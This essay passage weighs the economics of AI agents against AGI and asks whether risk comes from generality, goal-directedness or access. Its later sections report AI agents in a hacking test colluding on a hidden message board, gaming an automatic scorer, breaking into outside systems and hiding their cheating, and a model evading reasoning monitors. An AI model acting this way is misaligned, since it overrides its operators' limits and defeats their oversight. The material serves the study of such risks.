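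Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of Instagram or Netflix. Instagram is of little use until your friends join, and Netflix required a subscription, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT for free. Its growth then slowed, and a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million users. They also distinguish having access to a model from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

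In his talk, Narayanan said that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that people are 25% more productive while using it (0.5% × 25% = 0.125%). These figures are more than a year old and probably too low now, but they show how a technology can be widely used and still have little effect on the economy.

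Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms account for 32% of employment, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. The firms surveyed expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau's measure of adoption rose from 18% to 22% over eight months.

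McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if companies have installed agents but not yet reorganised around them, though we would also expect it if the agents aren't good enough. The figure counts companies that reported any effect, whatever its size, so it would have stayed at 37% even if those companies' gains had doubled.

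The surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between trying AI and reorganising around it, but can't confirm that the whole process will take decades, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. People could use AI without wiring a factory or buying a first computer, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably made it spread slightly faster than earlier technologies.

### The rest of the job

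Suppose an agent lets a worker do 60% of a job five times as fast but can't help with the rest. If the job used to take 100 hours, the first part falls from 60 hours to 12 and the rest still takes 40, for a total of 52. The worker is about 1.9 times as fast. If the agent did its 60% instantly, the job would still take 40 hours, and the worker would be only 2.5 times as fast.

Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share s of the job by a factor of k, then:

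overall speed = 1 / [(1 − s) + s / k]

| Share of the job AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is five times as fast | Overall speed if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 100% | 5 | No limit |

Supporters of agents can point to the first row, where an agent well short of AGI nearly doubles a worker's speed, and making the agent infinitely fast would add comparatively little. Those who think the large benefits require AGI can point to the rest of the table. To get beyond 2.5 times the worker's original speed, AI has to do more of the job, and the last tasks bring the biggest gains. If AI works at five times human speed, raising its share of the job from 60% to 80% adds 0.9 times the worker's original speed, and raising it from 80% to 100% adds another 2.2 times.

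Whether the first agent brings "most" of the benefit depends on how we measure benefit. A system that did the entire 100-hour job five times as fast would save 80 hours. The agent saves 48, or 60% of that. But the full system would also let a worker finish four extra jobs in the time one used to take, while the agent adds only 0.9 of a job, or 23% of that. Hours saved are the better measure when the amount of work is fixed, as with a company's annual accounts. Extra output matters more in medical research, where people would gladly have five times as much.

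The arithmetic doesn't show why AI can't do the other 40%. If those hours require judgement that models lack, a more general model might take them over. If they consist of meeting patients, signing documents or waiting for permits, AGI might not help much more than an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the second explanation is common. They say that earlier technologies have already delivered much of the possible productivity gain in the parts of a job that AI can do, and that the real bottlenecks often come from regulation and other outside constraints. In AI Snake Oil, they extend the argument to the whole economy and expect the weakest sector to limit long-term growth.

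The calculation also assumes that the worker can spend the saved time on the rest of the job. Suppose Anna writes software for 60 hours and Ben checks it for 40, and Ben is already working as much as he can. Making Anna five times as fast produces no more checked software until she takes over some of Ben's work. The company has to change both their jobs to get 1.9 times the output, and that is one reason adapting to partial automation takes time.

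### What programmers produced

The best evidence comes from programmers, because they adopted agents early and their software records almost everything they produce. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it is merged into the shared code.

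By April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues therefore used data on 802 developers to compare how each person's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

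Even that figure is uncertain, since developers chose when to start using AI and the most enthusiastic may differ from the rest. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In their main analysis, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising afterwards, as expected if people need time to learn. But the models also improved during those months. When they tested for an effect in August 2025, a month without a major model release, they found one as large as for the real releases, so they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of greater experience.

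The gain was 44% in code repositories that the company had created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. If this pattern holds elsewhere, banks and government departments that run on decades-old software will benefit more slowly than start-ups.

Checking also became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there is no sign of a sharp fall in quality. However, He and colleagues couldn't measure what the extra code was worth.

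Spending on one of the two main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. The tool could still be a bargain, because if an engineer costs $10,000 a month, $856 adds less than 9%, and a 46% increase in output would easily cover that if the new pull requests were as valuable as the old ones. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, so He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry.

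*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work further, closer to the point where it reaches customers. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

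| What developers produced | Multiple of previous output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to only 30% more releases. People still had to check the code, combine it with other work and prepare the product for launch. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where agents may have produced benefits.

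They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the AI's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. (At zero, the two would be like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels.) For a single stage in which the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

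output = [½ × c⁻³ + ½]^(−1/3)

Here c is the amount of code compared with before, and human effort stays the same. With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it rises by 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any reasonable weights would give a limit. On these assumptions, an AI that only wrote code would soon add little more output, however fast it became.

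However, the newer tools do more than write code. Autocomplete alone increased releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools. Demirer and colleagues found that the agents also helped at later stages, such as preparing whole pull requests. This is some of the best evidence that broader capability increases the final benefit. It also supports Ng's view, because the improvement came from agents short of AGI.

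### What AI companies earn

The revenue of the leading AI companies has grown much faster than one might expect from surveys of profit. The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's filing with US regulators in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), the company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

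Anthropic's reported run rate is harder to check. A run rate is what a company would earn in a year if revenue stayed at the level of a recent period. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on one unnamed person. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year, and notes that the filing leaves its own run-rate figure blank. The $65 billion figure is plausible for a company growing so fast, but the filing doesn't confirm it.

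OpenAI has published less. Its finance chief said that annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that annualised revenue was near $70 billion.

| Company | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion in 2025 | Regulatory filing |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Regulatory filing |
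| Anthropic | Over $65 billion annualised, July 2026 | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion annualised, 2025 | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Near $70 billion annualised, September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

A growing company's annualised revenue is higher than the revenue in its yearly accounts. Kahn gives OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 as $13 billion.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. But according to Financial Express, $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes and other agreements that investors can turn into shares. Anthropic's operations lost $693 million, about 4% of revenue, and made a profit in the second quarter.

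This growth is hard to reconcile with the view that AI spreads slowly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. Still, even if both companies' highest reported figures are right, they total about $135 billion a year, little more than a thousandth of the world economy.

Both sides can cite this revenue as evidence. Anthropic sells access to Claude, a general model, and many customers use it in agents for programming, research or analysis. Ng can argue that these customers are paying for useful agents without waiting for AGI. His opponents can reply that the customers are buying general capability, since the same model does all three jobs and each new version does them better.

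Revenue can also be more or less than what customers gain. Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use its models, so Anthropic earns money even when an agent wastes an hour on a dead end. Some companies may be spending heavily on experiments they will later abandon. On the other hand, many users get far more value than they pay for. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond the price.

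The cause of the growth is also unclear. According to Kahawatungu, customers who were already with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. They may have learned to use Claude better, or may be using it for jobs that earlier versions couldn't do. Anthropic seems to expect its future growth to depend on more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. That is good evidence of the company's strategy but only weak evidence of what its customers need.

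### Would slow adoption make AGI unnecessary?

Narayanan describes a future with much more capable AI than today's. He predicts that generative AI will play a part in most knowledge work, and that most human tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. One objection is that systems capable of this would already be AGI, or close to it. If a large company handed most decisions about products, hiring and prices to AI, the system would need much of the breadth people associate with AGI to make those decisions well.

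The company might instead use many narrower systems, such as one to forecast demand and another to set prices. This could work if the decisions were separate. But a new product affects both hiring and prices, and a large part of an executive's job is to weigh these effects against each other. A person would have to keep doing that part, or one of the systems would have to be fairly general.

The objection doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they never claim that AI will stay narrow. They write in AI Snake Oil that it isn't crazy to call OpenAI's o3 model AGI. In their view, the effects will be gradual however capable AI becomes, so the quality of a new model shouldn't change anyone's mind about the timing. But this means their argument supports Ng less than it first appears to. They give good reasons to work on adoption now, but a benefit that arrives slowly might still depend on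 much more capable AI.

Even if adoption starts slowly, it might speed up later. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. One difference could be how easily AI can be upgraded. A factory owner who wanted a better machine had to buy and install it, while a company that has reorganised around agents can switch to a better model in an afternoon, so its next gain could come much sooner than its first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that laws and customers would still need time to adapt, and they would probably be right in medicine, for example.

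### How to find out

An experiment could separate the effects that He and colleagues couldn't. A large company could randomly divide its teams into three groups with the same training and freedom to reorganise. One group would keep today's general model for two years. Another would get each new general model as it came out. The third would keep today's model but add specialised systems for whatever was slowing the group down, such as an agent trained only to review code.

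If the teams with the old model kept improving and ended up close to the others, most of the benefit would come from learning and reorganisation. If they soon levelled off while the teams with new models pulled ahead, better models would matter more. If the third group's specialised systems removed the bottlenecks just as well, the company wouldn't need further general capability to get the same benefit.

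The company would have to measure finished products or profits, because the number of pull requests could double without customers noticing any difference. It should also include work outside programming, where answers are harder to check automatically. One company's results couldn't answer the question for hospitals or schools, but the same comparison would be possible there.

Without such an experiment, the best sign that general capability matters would be a change in the pattern that Demirer and colleagues found. If new general models raised releases and app use almost as much as commits, without companies having to redesign their work, that would suggest that AI had taken over tasks that used to hold everything else up. It would also count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who are extremely sceptical that agents can be drop-in replacements for workers. They also predict that the world in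 2027 will be "pretty much like the world in 2025", which people can check soon.

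## Does the risk come from generality, from autonomy or from access?

More general models make agents more useful but may also make them more dangerous. Whether narrower agents would be safer depends on where the danger comes from, and people disagree about that. Some blame the model's broad skills, others its pursuit of goals, and others the power that people give it.

These views lead to different changes to the invoice agent. Someone worried about broad skills would give it a model with few skills beyond accounting. Someone worried about goals would have it answer questions about invoices instead of carrying out a job. Someone worried about power would keep the model but block it from sending emails or paying bills.

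### Skills that nobody asked for

The argument from generality has three premises:

1. Training on a broad range of material gives a model skills that its developers didn't ask for.
2. Some of those skills are dangerous.
3. Giving the model a narrow assignment doesn't remove them.

If all three are true, an agent with a modest job could still do a lot of damage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues defend the first premise in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They argue that models benefit greatly from learning about many subjects because they can then reason by analogy between them. By combining what it has learned, a model may acquire skills that nobody trained it for.

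OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra supports the second premise. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

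OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts also found that Astra could break into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, about seven months before Astra reached the next level.

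The announcement is weaker evidence for the first premise, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained Astra to have these skills. OpenAI wants security teams to use them for defence, so they may be partly intended. But the skills would be hard to leave out of any model that is good at programming, since finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

The argument also tends to conflate generality with capability. A model that was brilliant at breaking into computers but useless at everything else would be both narrow and dangerous. A self-driving car can kill someone, and a system that designs useful molecules might help someone design harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues make the more limited claim that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. So breadth probably matters more for loss of control than for accidents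 or deliberate misuse.

### Agents that pursue goals

Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about agency, the ability to act in the world to achieve goals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't know how to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and gains more resources and control.
3. A capable enough agent that pursued these things would come into conflict with people.

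They give two reasons for the first premise. Developers may specify the wrong goal, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Or they may specify the right goal and the system may learn a different one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end.

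The second premise describes what would be useful to an agent, which doesn't show that today's agents reliably seek to stay switched on. The worst outcomes Bengio and colleagues discuss, such as human extinction, involve systems much more capable than people. They accept that nobody knows how likely those outcomes are, and argue that, with harm this severe possible, developers should look for a safer way to get the benefits.

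One account of AI risk divides agency into three "pillars". Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer some outcomes and act to bring them about. On this account, most kinds of loss of control require all three, so removing any one would prevent them.

Goal-directedness differs somewhat from autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person approving its steps. An agent could pursue a goal stubbornly even if a person approved every step. Approval makes such an agent less dangerous, but a person who approves hundreds of steps a day may stop reading them carefully.

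### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose keeping an AI's intelligence while removing its goal-directedness and restricting its ability to affect the world. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the evidence, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

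The system wouldn't commit itself to one theory. It would weight every theory by how well it fits the evidence and how simple it is:

weight = P(evidence | theory) × 2^(−L)

Here L is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. After rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the system would average the theories' predictions:

P(harm) = Σ weight × P(harm | theory)

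Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old invoices. One theory is that the folder holds spare copies, and another is that it holds the only copies of some records. Both fit the evidence equally well, but the "only copies" theory takes two more bits to state, so it gets a weight of 20% and the "spare copies" theory gets 80%. If deletion has a 1% chance of causing harm under the "spare copies" theory and a 50% chance under the other, the overall chance is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would put the risk at 1% and might allow the deletion.

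A Scientist AI could therefore act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would build the guardrail by further training an existing frontier model. In the longer term, they would train the whole system from scratch, because they think imitating people and learning from rewards can both produce bad goals.

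They also want to stop the system from influencing events through its predictions. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win might help the candidate win. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in an imaginary world where the system didn't exist.

No computer can consider every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the Scientist AI's calculation, and researchers have tried the methods only on networks much smaller than frontier models. Someone could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having ordinary software do it, which is close to how a language-model agent already works. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and propose screening out risky questions with another copy of the Scientist AI, together with laws and other social controls.

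A Scientist AI could know about almost everything, so the proposal to build one isn't a case for narrow AI. According to the proposal, a guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. If the proposal is right, a very general system can be safe as long as it doesn't pursue goals. But a system that only answers questions can't do most of the work that businesses want from agents, so many businesses would probably use it only as a guardrail.

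### When would a narrow agent be safe?

Bengio and colleagues think some narrow agents might be safe enough if their abilities are too limited for them to escape control. Developers could train a model on data from only one field, or have a general system produce its training data. They would have to choose the field carefully so that the model didn't become an expert in persuasion or hacking. They could then limit the model to actions in that field, such as driving a car or running laboratory equipment for drug research, and add a guardrail.

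The invoice agent meets only some of these conditions. Its tools are limited to invoices, but the general model inside it may contain a lot of knowledge about persuasion and hacking. The same is probably true of most agents Ng recommends. Bengio and colleagues want to limit the model's knowledge as well as the tasks people give it, so their argument for narrow agents supports Ng's advice much less than it first seems to.

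Even truly narrow agents might be dangerous in combination. If two agents, perhaps one good at persuasion and another at programming, could achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it would be rational for them to do so, even if nobody had programmed them to. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. They conclude that the safest AI is one that isn't an agent.

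The argument about collusion is incomplete because agents have to communicate before they can cooperate, and a self-driving car and a laboratory robot have no obvious way to reach an agreement. The danger is greater for agents that share a language and a computer network, as language-model agents often do.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger depends on how people use AI. In AI Snake Oil, they define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on the environment people put it in. They complain that discussions of AGI often confuse the two. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" partly by what it can do, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by what people let it do, such as ordering materials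 and directing experiments.

Their argument is roughly this:

1. An AI system needs power as well as capability to cause a catastrophe.
2. People decide how much power to give it.
3. Businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and regulators can add to those reasons.

They conclude that people need not lose control at any level of capability. The distinction is useful even for small systems. If the invoice agent can only save drafts, it does little harm unless a person sends a bad one. With access to the company's bank account, the same model could pay thousands of pounds to the wrong firm.

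In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that people already give AI a lot of power. The US armed forces use it widely, and some people let it answer their emails without checking. Companies racing to build the best model also have a reason to tolerate errors. This counts against the third premise, but Narayanan and Kapoor could say it only shows that people need to make better decisions about how much power to give AI.

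A more serious objection is that intelligence has usually brought power. The writer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, pointing out that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. oliviahelens answers that powerful people hire intelligent ones, so intelligence is necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system skilled enough at deception or hacking might obtain access that nobody gave it, and that even an AI confined to one computer can influence the people who read its output. If they are right, the second premise fails for very capable systems, because people no longer decide how much power those systems have.

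### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing how well its models could attack computers. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

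Instead, they set up a shared message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The main model was one OpenAI had built for internal research.

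The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They quickly found a way to produce the secret answers without doing the work, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get round, so the attack gained them nothing.

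OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. One internal team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July didn't realise how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

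OpenAI hadn't applied several of its products' safeguards to the test, including safety filters and a system that reviews an agent's actions. Its software for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act wasn't running either. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and nobody independent has confirmed the claim because Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover safeguards.

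### Accident or overreach?

An agent causes an accident when it misunderstands the job, as when a WorkBench agent booked a meeting because it treated tasks due that day as overdue. It overreaches when it goes beyond its limits to get the job done. The overreach is deliberate if the agent recognises the limit in its written reasoning before crossing it, although such reasoning isn't a perfect record of how a model reaches a decision.

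Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that they had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time still joined in. Early reports had made the intrusion sound more like an accident. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may be right that the agents had no wish to cause damage.

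One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had received permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents put a lot of work into hiding their cheating, but Greenblatt reports that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

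### What caused the intrusion?

The intrusion is strong evidence that agents can gain access that nobody meant to give them. It refutes the simplest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in which a system has only the power people choose to give it. But OpenAI's choices still mattered a great deal, because it had connected the agents to an internal service that could reach the internet and had left its monitors off. A model's environment can also greatly change its behavior. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

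The case also shows a weakness in the argument about business incentives. OpenAI protected its customers with stronger safeguards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the failure happened in an internal test, where there were no customers to protect and the company wanted to see what its models could do without restrictions.

The agents attacked others because they were pursuing a goal. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would have been harmless. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during the model's training and that the training had then reinforced it. According to CyberScoop (2026), the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend)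 as of security.

The agents' behaviour only partly matches Bengio and colleagues' theory. The agents gathered passwords and control over computers, which would be useful for almost any goal, and they colluded. But some deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the group, which an agent determined to preserve itself wouldn't do.

Generality is harder to blame. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack this target. A specialised hacking model might have attacked it too if it had been just as persistent. However, the agents also had to negotiate, divide up work and read a research paper about the test, and a model that knew only about software flaws might not have been able to do any of that.

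The number of agents also increased the risk. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. Once the agents could communicate, one success could help all the others. Testing one agent at a time would greatly underestimate this risk.

### Narrow assignments, general models

Hugging Face wasn't the only outside company affected. According to OpenAI, on 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym answers took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service. It found no answers there but gained a base for later attacks.

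All these agents had limited assignments and ran on general models. These cases are good evidence that a narrow assignment is not enough to make an agent safe. They do little to show that generality is the cause, because almost every language-model agent now runs on a general model, including the ones that cause no trouble. The attacks also arose from a hacking test that OpenAI deliberately ran with reduced safeguards, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary office agent would overreach.

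### Do more capable models do less harm?

More capable models cause much less harm in WorkBench's office tasks, which suggests that capability isn't the main cause of harm. But WorkBench mostly measures accidents, and a model that interprets instructions more accurately will cause fewer of them.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI designed a test of overreach. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks, planted tempting targets around them, and turned off the usual protections against cyber misuse. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. However, OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it had already studied, so Astra's result is weak evidence that it will stay within its limits elsewhere.

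A better-behaved model can also be more dangerous, if it is more likely to succeed when it does overreach. The chance that a run ends in serious overreach can be written as:

risk = a × s × (1 − m)

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits, s is the chance that the attempt would succeed if nothing stopped it, and m is the chance that safeguards stop it. Suppose a weak model makes an attempt in 20% of runs and would succeed 5% of the time, while a strong model makes an attempt in 5% of runs and would succeed 80% of the time. If safeguards stop half the attempts, the risk is 0.5% for the weak model and 2% for the strong one, which is four times as high even though the strong model makes fewer attempts. Safeguards that stopped 90% of the strong model's attempts would cut its risk to 0.4%.

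The formula also explains why each side in the debate can find support for its view. Training affects a, capability affects s, and limits and monitoring affect m. If any one part of the formula is close to zero, the risk is small however large the other parts are.

A more capable model can be harder to stop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Most of that drop may reflect better behaviour, but some of it could be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

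Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of software systems, would object to judging safety by any of these scores alone. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, and that a reliable model isn't necessarily safe. The Hugging Face intrusion fits his view because OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour weeks earlier, but the warning didn't reach the right people.

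A business that builds an invoice agent on a model like Astra can't remove the model's hacking skills and has little influence over its training. But it can keep the bank account password off any system the agent might reach, which is much safer than telling the agent not to pay bills.

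## Are narrower agents an alternative to AGI or a route to it?

A business can limit what its own agent can access, but it can't decide what everyone else builds. Narrower agents will be an alternative to AGI only if they stay narrow even when their owners could gain by making them more autonomous or more general. They might also speed up the arrival of AGI, because agents can combine their abilities and some do AI research.

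### Why tools become agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He thought a tool AGI would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

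The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. By Amdahl's law, a person who has to approve every action limits the speed of the whole process. If a trader's approval takes half the time between a price change and a trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

People can also become the weakest part of the system. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most moves to the program and chose between its suggestions. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

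Branwen's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a firm's invoices need a manager's signature above some amount between £1 and £1,000, and a model has to find that amount. If it can choose which amounts to test, it can start with £500, then try £250 or £750 depending on the result, and find the threshold in about ten tests. With random examples, it might need a thousand or more. Similarly, AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself, after reaching a professional level by imitating human games.

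He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The Hugging Face intrusion shows how badly that assumption can fail, and "at least as good" doesn't account for the harm such failures cause.

The economic argument is stronger than the argument about learning. Much of the argument about learning concerns choices made during training or while computing an answer, such as which examples to study or how long to think. A developer could let a model make all those choices and still sell a product that only answers questions. Language models also acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything, although training by reward later made them better at reasoning and using tools.

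*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Andrew Ng's advice to turn existing workflows into agents is part of the same trend. Ng and the supporters of tool AI both want something more modest than AGI, but Ng favors giving systems more autonomy, while supporters of tool AI favor giving them less.

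Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Chess is a favourable example for his argument, because a game has a clear winner and nobody has to answer for a bad move. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge even if the doctor slows things down, since patients and courts want someone to be responsible.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool might lead to an agent. If a user asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of everything the user controls, including the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act. The user could insist on a plan that only people carry out, but it might be worse.

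### Many services in place of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler expected a different outcome. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. His argument is roughly this:

1. People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft.
2. A complete set of services would include developing new services on request.
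3. A single general agent would therefore add little that the services couldn't provide.

Drexler thinks a system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals. He uses translation as an example of a service that can be both highly capable and safe. A translation system might improve by learning history, psychology and engineering, but its only task would still be to turn one text into another.

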